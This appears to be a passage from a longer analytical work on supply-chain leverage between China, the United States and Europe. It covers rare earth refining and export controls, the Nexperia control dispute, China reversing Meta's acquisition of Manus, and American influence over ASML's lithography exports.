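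Heavy rare earths show most clearly how little China's position depends on its own mines. Myanmar mined more than 40 percent of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, about as much as China, but for decades it has sent its ore to China for refining. *The Coming Rare Earth Revolution And How To Profit*, an investor's note reposted on iTiger, puts China's share of refined heavy rare earths above 99 percent. The note is a weak source for an exact number, but the IEA lists very few industrial refineries outside China.

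Chinese refiners have cheap energy and chemicals, experienced staff, and nearby magnet factories to buy what they make. The IEA finds that the first chemical steps cost 2.5 to 10 times as much outside China. Equipment is another obstacle for producers elsewhere. Magnet makers can save dysprosium through grain boundary diffusion, which puts the metal only where it is needed. But IEA (2026) reports that just one company outside China supplies the equipment for this, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

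The Chinese government also sets quotas for mining and separation, and after 2016 it concentrated them in six state-owned groups. By February 2024 one group held every quota for mining the clays that yield most of China's heavy rare earths. Foreign miners who needed a Chinese refiner faced a change similar to the one in the Shapley example, where the copper owner's share fell when the zinc owners merged.

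### A mine without a refinery

Mountain Pass, in the California desert, was the world's main source of rare earths for much of the late twentieth century. Its owner stopped mining in 2002, after Chinese producers undercut it and a pipeline leaked radioactive waste water. In 2010, when Chinese export limits were driving up prices, another company, Molycorp, raised money to reopen the mine. It spent more than a billion dollars rebuilding the site with its own separation plant. But prices collapsed, the plant never reached its planned output, and Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in June 2015.

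Two years later the investors behind a new company, MP Materials, bought the mine for about $20 million. A Chinese company, Shenghe Resources, took a minority stake and bought the concentrate to sell to refiners in China.

Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, estimates that American mines produced concentrate containing 42,400 tonnes of rare earth oxide in 2021. The country exported 45,700 tonnes of ores and compounds that year, roughly everything it mined and perhaps some older stock. American plants made 120 tonnes of compounds and metals. Between 2021 and 2024 the United States bought 71 percent of its imported compounds and metals from China.

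Owning the mine did not give the United States finished magnets or much power to deny ore to China. American mines produced about 13 percent of the world's rare earths in 2025, by weight of oxide, while China's own quota was more than five times American output. If the United States stopped exporting concentrate to China, Chinese refiners would lose some business and MP Materials would lose its main customer.

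MP Materials began to separate light rare earths itself, and American output of compounds and metals rose from 800 tonnes in 2023 to 8,900 in 2025. Das (2026) reports in *MP's Q3 Revenues Jump 176%* that the company stopped selling concentrate to China in July 2025. It now refines or stores the concentrate, which had brought in $42 million in the first nine months of 2025.

The company could afford to stop because it had a new backer, the US Department of Defense. That month the department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials and to take all the magnets from a planned factory called 10X for ten years, according to S&P Global. In August the department lent the company $150 million to build a plant for separating heavy rare earths.

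The government also set a ten-year price floor of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the mixture that magnet makers buy, and pays the difference when the market price is lower. Molycorp had no such protection when prices fell. The floor was about 60 percent above the average 2025 price of $69, but by the third quarter of 2026 prices had risen so far that the government owed only $8.1 million on sales of 1,020 tonnes, or about $8 a kilogram.

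MP Materials (2026) reported a record 1,018 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium for that quarter, 41 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate it would supply a little under a tenth of what countries outside China use. It had completed the tests that General Motors requires before buying its magnets, and it expected its first sales of finished magnets in the last quarter of 2026. It still made a net loss of $20.7 million, and its revenue included $31.6 million from a single sale of mixed heavy rare earths from its stocks. The finance chief warned that magnet shipments would grow slowly, according to finanzen.at's *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (2026).

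The mine gave the American government a starting point, since the separation plant stands beside it and nobody abroad can cut off the ore. But the new owners needed about nine years and a great deal of public money to get from buying the mine to selling a magnet.

### Lynas and its Japanese customers

The Australian company Lynas mines at Mount Weld in Western Australia. It built its own separation plant at Kuantan in Malaysia, which opened in 2012, instead of selling concentrate to China. Japanese lenders backed by their government provided $250 million in 2011. Japan's magnet factories needed oxides, so Lynas also had customers.

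A plant in a third country has its own weaknesses. Many Malaysians objected to the radioactive waste, and their government pressed Lynas to move the early chemical steps elsewhere. Lynas built a plant for those steps at Kalgoorlie, in Australia.

Lynas survived the low prices that ruined Molycorp, and the IEA still counts Kuantan and Mountain Pass as the two largest refineries outside China. Lynas can decide who gets its oxides, but not how many magnets the world makes without China, because most magnet makers outside China are in Japan, which had only about 5 percent of world output in 2024. In 2005 Japan made nearly half of the world's sintered magnets, the powerful type that electric cars use.

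### Quotas in 2010, licences in 2025

The Japanese loan followed a supply scare that began in September 2010, when a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain, and rare earth shipments from China to Japan slowed or stopped for about two months. China denied ordering an embargo, but it had already tightened its export quotas for all foreign buyers that summer. According to the IEA, prices rose as much as tenfold.

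Japan responded by funding Lynas and helping its manufacturers use less rare earth material. The IEA finds that Japan's total demand for rare earths is now 30 percent below the 2010 level. Other countries challenged China's quotas at the World Trade Organization, and China removed the quotas after losing the case.

Under the theory of substitutes, a cut-off should speed up replacements and cheap supply should slow them down. Both happened in turn. Lynas and Molycorp raised money while prices were high. Prices then fell, Molycorp failed, and China's share of magnet production kept growing. China kept its position after using its power in 2010, apparently because it went back to selling cheaply before many competitors were ready.

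On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. The list did not include neodymium and praseodymium, which make up most of a magnet's rare earth content. Even so, magnet exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or closed factories temporarily. China then granted licences, and magnet exports recovered.

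On 9 October China extended the controls to equipment for milling, separating and refining rare earths, and to five more elements, among them holmium, which magnet makers had started using in place of the elements on the April list. From December it would also require licences for goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology, even if they never crossed a border. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) gives the threshold as 0.1 percent of an item's value. Although China could hardly inspect a sale between two German companies, it could refuse the seller's next licence.

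The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, about a thousand times the value of the rare earths themselves. The estimate adds up the sales of products that contain the magnets, such as cars, laptops and aircraft, and assumes that China grants no licences. It shows how many industries are exposed but is a poor forecast of their losses, because manufacturers would draw on stocks, redesign some products and pay almost any price for the rare earths they still needed. Rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, and if their price tripled, the car would cost only 0.1 percent more. The factory closures of spring 2025 are better evidence of the likely damage, since they came within weeks of a much narrower measure.

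### The price of the truce

Trump answered the October rules by threatening a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month, and in November China suspended the rules for a year. It also suspended an earlier ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, other metals that chip and weapons makers use.

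Reporter's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία με ερωτηματικά* ("A trade truce with question marks"), a Greek article relaying CNBC, lists the American concessions. The United States halved a 20 percent tariff that it had linked to fentanyl and suspended port fees on Chinese ships for a year. It also postponed the "Affiliates Rule" of 29 September, which extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. It dropped its threatened 100 percent tariff too, although China's own rules had provoked that threat.

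The clearest sign that China's controls worked is that the United States postponed the Affiliates Rule, which it had announced ten days before China's October rules. This was a concession on export controls, which earlier administrations had treated as a matter of national security. The tariff cut is harder to attribute to rare earths alone, because China had also stopped buying American soybeans and now promised to buy more.

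The evidence on chips is weaker. Trump said he and Xi had discussed chip exports by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, but had not discussed Blackwell, its most advanced generation. On 8 December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the older H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) attributes the decision to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive and a White House adviser. The decision may have helped sustain the truce, but nobody has shown that China traded rare earths for it. By mid-May 2026 Nvidia had not delivered a single H200 to the ten approved Chinese buyers.

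China kept the April licences throughout. Johnston notes that in late 2025 China began issuing general licences to selected exporters, which should reduce delays. But in May 2026 exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium were still about half their level before the controls, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth deal confirmed*. A think tank estimated that rare earth exports to the United States were about 75 percent below their earlier level, according to a CNN report of November 2026 republished by HeadTopics as *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実* ("Trump and Xi show off cooperation on AI, but a harsh reality remains"). The two figures probably cover different goods and periods. Magnet exports had recovered by the end of 2025, so China seems to sell finished magnets more freely than the materials that foreign magnet makers need, whether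 or not its officials intend that.

In June 2026 China banned exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to MP Materials and another American company, USA Rare Earth. Both said they had already largely stopped using Chinese equipment and materials, and their share prices rose, according to Investing News Network's *China Hits US Rare Earths Companies with Export Curbs* (2026). If they had, the ban would have done them little harm.

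On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rules for two months, until 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The tariff truce ends on the same day. China has also extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, but VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that ordinary licensing continues and that China still forbids sales for American military use.

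These short extensions let China repeat the threat without carrying it out. In mid-November the United States tightened its rules on AI chips again, and China threatened countermeasures but left the rare earth rules suspended. One economist in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought bringing them back would destroy the truce. China's hold on rare earths has won it delays and tariff cuts but has not stopped the United States from adding chip restrictions.

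### How soon others can refine

Refining capacity for light rare earths is already growing outside China. China's refining share fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025 because new plants opened in the United States and Malaysia increased its output. Little of this can be a response to the 2025 controls, because refineries take years to build. The IEA expects China's share to fall to 70 percent by 2035 if projects open on time. *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much*, a Reuters analysis of IEA data, finds that the United States could meet about 95 percent of its own demand for magnet rare earths by 2030, also if projects open on time.

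Most other countries will take longer. Outside China and Myanmar, existing refineries and their planned expansions would meet only a quarter of demand by 2035. Lynas plans to add 17,200 tonnes a year at Kuantan and MP Materials 5,250 tonnes at Mountain Pass, counting all rare earths. Two other Australian companies, Arafura and Iluka, plan new refineries of 17,000 and 13,500 tonnes. In June 2026 the G7 group of rich democracies set a goal that no single outside country should supply more than 60 percent of rare earths and magnets by 2030. The IEA forecasts that China's share of refining will still be well above 60 percent in 2035.

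Magnet production outside China is further behind. MP Materials expects to start commissioning its 10X factory in late 2028, which would raise the company's magnet capacity to about 10,000 tonnes a year. All the magnet and alloy projects outside China announced by early 2026 would together produce about 57,000 tonnes in 2035, roughly what China exported in 2025. The IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to grow by half over the same period. Without magnet factories to supply, the owners of new mines could end up selling oxides to China, much as Mountain Pass's owner once sold it concentrate.

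Processing capacity outside China is developing most slowly for heavy rare earths. A refinery may need up to 40 times as many separation stages for them as for light ones, and the best sources are clays found mostly in southern China and Myanmar. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, found that at least five American companies were developing commercial-scale plants in 2025, but none produced steadily at that scale.

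Lynas is the main exception. Argus Media lists its Malaysian and Australian operations as producing dysprosium and terbium, and Lynas announced another heavy separation plant in Malaysia in October 2025. MP Materials is close to producing them too, although accounts of its progress differ. Das wrote in November 2026 that it would soon begin commissioning its heavy separation plant, while *MP Materials Aktie* (2026), on a German stock-market site, puts the start of refining in the third quarter and forecasts separated terbium and dysprosium by the end of the year. Neither source gives the plant's capacity. To get more ore, the US government has approved a $465 million loan to a mine in Brazil that works the same kind of clay.

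The United States imported only about 100 tonnes of heavy rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, excluding those in magnets and other finished goods, so one or two successful plants could make a real difference to its defence industry. Carmakers need far more, and for now the shortage raises the prices they pay. In the spring of 2026, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. The Reuters analysis forecasts that China will still dominate heavy rare earth processing after the United States can supply most of its own light rare earths.

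## Nexperia, 2025 to 2026

The chip maker Nexperia owned both its European factories and the Chinese plant that finished most of their output, whereas the owners of Mountain Pass sold their concentrate to Chinese refineries owned by other companies. Nexperia still lost the use of its Chinese plant in the autumn of 2025, after the Dutch government intervened to stop its European operations from moving to China.

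Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and grew out of the semiconductor business of the Dutch electronics company Philips. Wingtech Technology, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle*. Wingtech's founder and controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive.

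Nexperia makes simple chips for jobs such as switching a current or protecting a circuit from a surge. Cars and household electronics contain large numbers of them. Nexperia says it ships more than 110 billion products a year, and Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) puts the company's 2024 revenue at $2.06 billion. The average product therefore sells for less than two cents.

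Chips are made in two stages. "Front-end" plants build the circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. "Back-end" plants cut the wafers into chips, then package and test them. Nexperia makes its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and has back-end plants in Dongguan and Wuxi in China, in Malaysia and in the Philippines. The head of its Chinese unit said that about 70 percent of its shipments came from Dongguan before the dispute (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

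The Dutch minister of economic affairs told parliament that the two stages could not exist without each other. That was true of Nexperia in the short run. But other Chinese companies make wafers, and other Asian factories package chips, so each half of the company could replace the other given enough time.

### The minister's order

Nexperia's Chinese ownership had caused it trouble in the West for years. The British government had made it give up a chip plant in Wales, and in late 2023 its managers asked the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs to help it win recognition as a Dutch company. Van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, reports that Zhang resisted the changes this would have required.

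The United States had put Wingtech on its Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to Nexperia because Wingtech owned it.

The next day the Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952. Hennis (2025), in *Nexperia*, notes that no minister had ever issued one under the act before. For up to a year, Karremans could block any decision that might harm Nexperia's production capacity, know-how or survival. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) observed that the act sets no criteria for using such powers, which seems to leave a minister wide discretion.

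Karremans gave his reasons on 14 October in a *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) ("Letter from the Minister of Economic Affairs"). He accused Zhang, the chief executive, of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned and that had no connection with Nexperia. In a second letter in November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs added that there had been plans to close or run down the European sites once the transfer was far enough along. Wingtech rejects the accusations and says nobody has produced proof.

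In the same November letter, Karremans denied that the Netherlands had taken control of the company. The order let the state supervise the company and stop harmful decisions, and he had designed it so that normal production and exports could continue everywhere.

He also said that he had acted without instructions from any other country. Calatayud and Kirby report in *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* that American officials had warned the Dutch government that Nexperia would go on a trade blacklist unless its Chinese owner was out. Given that warning and the timing of the order, American policy very likely played a part, but it may have done so indirectly, by influencing Zhang. A Dutch court later found signs that he had changed Nexperia's strategy because he expected sanctions. That change could have led to the transfers that alarmed the minister.

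### The court's measures

Separately, on 1 October several of Nexperia's directors brought a case before the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes over how companies are run. The Dutch state joined the case as an interested party to explain its order.

On 7 October the chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The shares still belong to Yuching Holding, the company through which Wingtech owns Nexperia, but Yuching cannot use its voting majority while the case lasts. It kept one share so it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

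The minister's order restricted what Nexperia's managers could do, and the court's measures changed who the managers were. China's response was a third measure, with its own legal basis and its own history:

| Measure | Began | Effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch minister's order | 30 September 2025 | Minister can block transfers of plant, money and know-how | Minister suspended it on 19 November 2025 |
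| Chinese export control | 4 October 2025 | Nexperia's Chinese sites need a licence to supply customers | China began granting exemptions in November 2025 |
| Dutch court's measures | October 2025 | Zhang cannot act as director, and an administrator votes the shares | Court upheld them on 11 February 2026 |

### Two stoppages

China's export control cut off the finished chips from Dongguan, while the plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept delivering as usual. Karremans reported that uncertainty about licences and long waits for them left customers short of chips and stopped some production lines. Honda cut output at a plant in Canada, and Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers* reports that the company also temporarily suspended production at factories in China and Japan. The low price of the chips did not limit the damage, which is consistent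 with what the theory of cut-offs predicts.

The company then split. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), published in November, the Dutch side accused its Chinese managers of ignoring instructions, refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts for customers' payments. It also said they had misappropriated the corporate seals, the stamps Chinese companies use to make documents binding.

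According to the timeline in Caixin Global's *Nexperia denies rumors of China EU deal to resolve dispute over control* (2025), the Dutch side stopped supplying wafers to its Chinese unit on 26 October, citing the unpaid bills. The Chinese unit blamed the Dutch side for interrupting its production.

Nexperia replied that Dongguan should have enough wafers and finished products for several months, because deliveries had continued in October while China was holding up exports. The Chinese unit says it delivered more than 11 billion chips to over 800 customers after mid-October, so it had some stock. But Dongguan's usual output, at 70 percent of Nexperia's normal shipments, would be more than 6 billion products a month, so 11 billion is less than two months' output.

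The governments backed down before the company did. On 30 October, the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year as part of the trade truce. On 1 November, China said it would exempt some exports from the control, and chips began leaving Dongguan again that month. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, calling the suspension a response to China's goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of equipment or know-how between its sites.

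Calatayud and Kirby reported that the Dutch government had handed Nexperia back to Wingtech. Their publisher, Dow Jones, corrected the report because the court's measures were still in force. Wingtech wanted the ministry to withdraw its support for the court proceedings, but the minister insisted that the government had no control over the court.

China's export stop therefore achieved less than its effect on carmakers might suggest. It probably hastened the suspension of the minister's order, and it may have helped get the Affiliates Rule suspended, though the rare earth controls were a much bigger threat to the United States. It did not get Zhang reinstated or restore Wingtech's votes. Karremans could suspend his own order as a concession, but those two decisions were up to a court.

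On 11 February 2026 the chamber ordered a formal investigation. Its summary, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, describes careless handling of a conflict of interest. It also describes signs that Zhang had broken agreements with the ministry, restricted the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal. The judges kept the earlier measures in place and said the minister's order had played no role in their decision.

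This lends some support to the minister's account, but the court found only valid reasons to doubt Zhang's management of the company. After the investigators report, the court will decide whether there was mismanagement. It did not rule on the minister's largest claim, that Nexperia's wafer production would soon have left Europe if he had not acted.

### How each half replaced the other

Nexperia's Chinese unit began looking for new wafer suppliers in the last quarter of 2025. In December it sent distributors a letter naming WingSkySemi, a Shanghai plant with a stated capacity of 30,000 wafers a month, as its planned source of wafers for car chips. Zhang, whom the Dutch court had suspended from running Nexperia, controls WingSkySemi, so the plan would make him a main supplier to the breakaway unit.

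In March 2026 the Chinese unit said it had begun making several of Nexperia's products on 12-inch wafers. The Dutch side cannot make these wafers in Europe, according to The Business Times' *Nexperia China says it has begun producing its own chips*. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, and the Chinese unit says it yields 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips. The unit has also lowered the prices of some products.

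By August 2026, Nexperia China was announcing complete Chinese supply chains for two product lines, logic chips and a type of transistor called a MOSFET. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) repeats the company's count of 330 days without foreign wafers. That count would have started in late September 2025, around the date of the minister's order, but the wafers stopped only in late October. Measured from late October, the replacement took about ten months.

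It was also less complete than the announcement implied. In September the unit's head told Yicai Global that the new wafers had reached "risk production", an early stage before full-volume manufacturing, only in July and August. Dongguan was "gradually" recovering, and the three main product lines would have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. People in the industry thought competitors had probably taken some of the unit's customers in the meantime.

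The Dutch side needed packaging, and in November 2025 it promised to expand its other sites in phases during 2026. The Star's *Nexperia's Chinese parent says company's Dutch unit seeking to permanently strip its control* (2025) reports that Wingtech accused the Dutch managers of conspiring to create a supply chain without China and to strip Wingtech of control permanently. By then, the Chinese unit was looking for its own wafers.

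By May 2026 the Dutch side could supply many kinds of product as usual and expected the rest to return to normal during the year, according to Nexperia's *Company message* (2026). It had also bought packaging and other manufacturing capacity from outside companies. Its third-quarter revenue was $389 million, up 9.3 percent from the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026).

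That is about 75 percent of the quarterly average in 2024, when the company still had its Chinese plants. It is a strong recovery for a business that used to send 70 percent of its shipments through Dongguan. The number of finished chips sold may have recovered less, because the Dutch side also sells unpackaged wafers directly to customers, and several makers of similar chips had raised their prices.

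Each half of Nexperia replaced the other much faster than the owners of Mountain Pass replaced Chinese refineries. The products were simple and the designs already existed. The Dutch side had working plants in Malaysia and the Philippines that it could expand, and the Chinese unit could buy from wafer plants that were already running.

The Dutch side of Nexperia stopped including five Chinese subsidiaries in its accounts from 1 October 2025. It booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year, nearly three times its operating income of $414 million before those losses. Wingtech reported a net loss of 8.7 billion yuan for 2025, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 94 percent lower than a year earlier.

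Karremans had wanted to keep the two halves dependent on each other because he thought this made Europe's chip supply more secure. The two stoppages instead gave each half good reason to become independent. By autumn 2026 both halves were close to having an outside option, as in the Shapley examples, and neither was under much pressure to accept the other's terms.

### Lawsuits and a proposed split

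In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a Dongguan court, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment business, ITEC. It also froze their shares in Chinese subsidiaries, including Nexperia's 100 percent stake in its main Chinese unit.

On 2 November the same court barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, patents and other assets. The penalty is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) a day, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in Infobae.

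Nexperia announced its own suit in Amsterdam the next day. It did not name a sum, but Wingtech disclosed that the suit sought $2 billion plus interest from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries. The Dutch side says the defendants broke internal agreements and built a separate Chinese supply chain to compete with it. Wingtech denies the allegations and said in early November that it had not yet received a formal summons.

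Wingtech also revealed that the Dutch court's appointees had proposed splitting Nexperia in two. Wingtech would keep the Chinese operations and a minority stake in the rest, and outside investors would take the majority. Wingtech rejected this as effectively expropriation, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, and accused the appointees of discriminating against Chinese investors. China's commerce ministry also calls the Dutch court's "wrongful ruling" a key obstacle to a settlement.

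The split would largely make official what had already happened. It would also give the Dutch side some protection from American policy. The Affiliates Rule depends on who owns a company, so transferring the votes to an administrator does not remove Nexperia from its scope. Reducing Wingtech's stake below half would. The United States has suspended the rule only until 10 January 2027 (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027*, 2026).

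Legal ownership now gives little control on either side. Wingtech owns Nexperia but cannot vote its shares, while Nexperia cannot give orders to its main Chinese subsidiary or see that unit's accounts. In October 2026 the Dutch side said it had received no substantive answer to its requests for financial information, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

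Dutch law secured control of the votes on the shares, the patents held by the Dutch company, and the wafer plants. The plants are in Germany and Britain, but their managers obeyed the head office, and Karremans said that European governments broadly supported him. Nexperia's new managers could therefore direct the European and South-East Asian half of the business and decide who received its wafers.

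Dutch law did not give the Dutch side control of the Dongguan plant, its staff, its bank accounts or its Chinese customers. It also did not stop the Chinese unit from making the same products with what its engineers already knew. The Dutch side may own the patents, but it would have to go to a Chinese court to enforce them in China.

### Manus: know-how under another country's law

Skilled people, unlike machines and shares, can move out of a government's legal reach. In December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human help. Its developers had started in China, then moved their headquarters and core team to Singapore and stopped serving Chinese users.

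Meta completed its purchase of Manus early in 2026 and built some of Manus's technology into its own products. Chinese regulators were already reviewing the deal, and in March they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April China's main economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

Meta began undoing its acquisition of the AI startup Manus after China blocked the deal. By June, it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out Manus's product, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a person briefed on the order who thought that undoing a completed deal would be hard and that China mainly wanted to discourage others.

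Manus's early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy it back from Meta for about $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) ("Manus resumes independent operation; Tencent and other original shareholders buy it back from Meta") reported the buy-back in August. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* confirms that Manus did so on 1 September under its founding team.

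The Dutch government had authority over Nexperia's head office but not over the people who ran its Dongguan factory. China was in the opposite position with Manus. The company had moved to Singapore, but Chinese border officials could stop two of its founders from leaving China, and some of its former investors were Chinese. The travel ban probably exerted strong pressure, although neither Meta nor the founders have explained why they complied.

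China reversed the sale within about four months of its order, and Meta lost both the company and its founders. After the buy-back, Meta's engineers still had whatever knowledge they had gained from Manus while building its technology into Meta's products.

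## American influence over Dutch chip-making machines

The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. Like Nexperia's head office, ASML is subject to Dutch law, and the Dutch government decides what it may export from the Netherlands. But since 2018 the United States has pressed that government to keep ASML's best machines out of China. The United States has largely succeeded, although it has no stake in ASML and most of the company's factories are outside the country.

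### Printing circuits with light

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints the circuit pattern. A lithography machine projects light from a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer. The factory repeats this cycle for each layer of the chip, and the whole process can take six months, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025.

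A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the width of the smallest feature a machine can print:

width = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, the numerical aperture (NA) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ is a factor that engineers lower by refining the process. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or more. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard model has an NA of 0.33. If k₁ is 0.3 for both, the immersion machine can print features 43 nanometres wide and the EUV machine 12 nanometres.

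Chipmakers can get finer patterns from an immersion machine by multi-patterning, which means splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them in turn. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to overlaying several stencils. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a risk of misalignment, which can ruin the chip. An EUV machine can often print the same layer in one exposure. Even factories with EUV machines use DUV for most layers, because only the finest ones need EUV's shorter wavelength.

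Canon and Nikon of Japan compete with ASML in DUV machines, but only ASML sells EUV machines. EUV light is difficult to produce. ASML makes it by firing a laser at droplets of tin. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Less than 1 percent of the energy from the source reaches the wafer. According to CSIS, many in the industry, including Intel, doubted that such an expensive technology would ever be practical. ASML introduced its main line of EUV machines in 2013 and shipped the first one for mass production in 2018. A new competitor would have to repeat this development work and find suppliers that could support it.

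### Mirrors from Germany, light from San Diego

ASML has about 5,100 suppliers but only one for many EUV parts. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is its sole source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, under an exclusive arrangement. ASML says that if Zeiss ended the relationship, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

The light sources come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. Owning Cymer spares ASML from bargaining with it, but the factory is still under American jurisdiction. The United States, like Arland in the smelter example, can therefore stop a foreign owner's goods at the border.

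Customers also depend on ASML after a sale, because the machines need spare parts, software updates and repairs. EUV machines require constant upkeep by ASML's own employees, according to *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. By withholding this service, ASML can reduce a factory's output years after delivering the equipment, which a seller of uranium ore could not do.

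The Netherlands, Germany and the United States could each stop ASML from making EUV machines, but none of them could keep production going alone. Withholding Cymer's light sources would do the United States great harm, because it would cut off new machines for Intel and for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes processors for Nvidia and Apple. A threat to do so may have influenced the Dutch, but Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, a detailed account of the first American campaign, does not mention one.

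The United States is also strong in the other machines a chip factory needs. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts the American share of value added in chipmaking equipment at 41 percent in 2024, with Europe and Japan at 24 percent each. Those shares explain why American officials wanted allies to join in, since Dutch and Japanese companies could take some of the orders if only American companies stopped selling to China.

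### When American law covers foreign goods

American export law applies to some goods that foreign companies make abroad, depending partly on their share of American content. In 2019, a company generally needed an American licence to ship a sensitive product to China if controlled American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value.

The foreign direct product rule ignores that share. As Timewell (2026), a consultancy in Japan, explains, it asks how the product was made. The rule has 11 variants with different lists of products and customers, but in general a foreign-made product needs an American licence when all of these conditions hold:

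- The maker used certain kinds of American technology or software. It is enough if the factory, or a major piece of equipment in it, is itself a product of that technology or software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls.
- The product is of a type that the variant covers.
- The product is going to a country that the variant names, or the seller knows that it is for a listed company.
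- No exemption applies to the country it is shipped from.

A foreign chip factory that tests its wafers on American equipment may therefore need American permission to supply a Chinese customer, even if its chips contain no American parts. The United States used the rule in 2020 to cut off Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, from foreign chip factories.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the method to chipmaking equipment. It exempted 33 countries, which are listed in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024). They include the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan, where ASML also has factories. Without the exemption, the rule could have applied to ASML's exports from the Netherlands. The exemption gave the Dutch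 a reason to keep their own controls strict, since the United States could withdraw it.

American export controls are easier to enforce against a foreign company that has something to lose in the United States. ASML has factories in California and Connecticut, and American employees and customers. The United States also restricts what American citizens and residents may do to support advanced Chinese chip factories, even when the equipment is not American.

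### How the Dutch came to refuse

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. American officials looked for a way to block the sale. According to Reuters, a Commerce Department audit found that the machine's American content was below the 25 percent threshold, so the officials had to persuade the Dutch instead.

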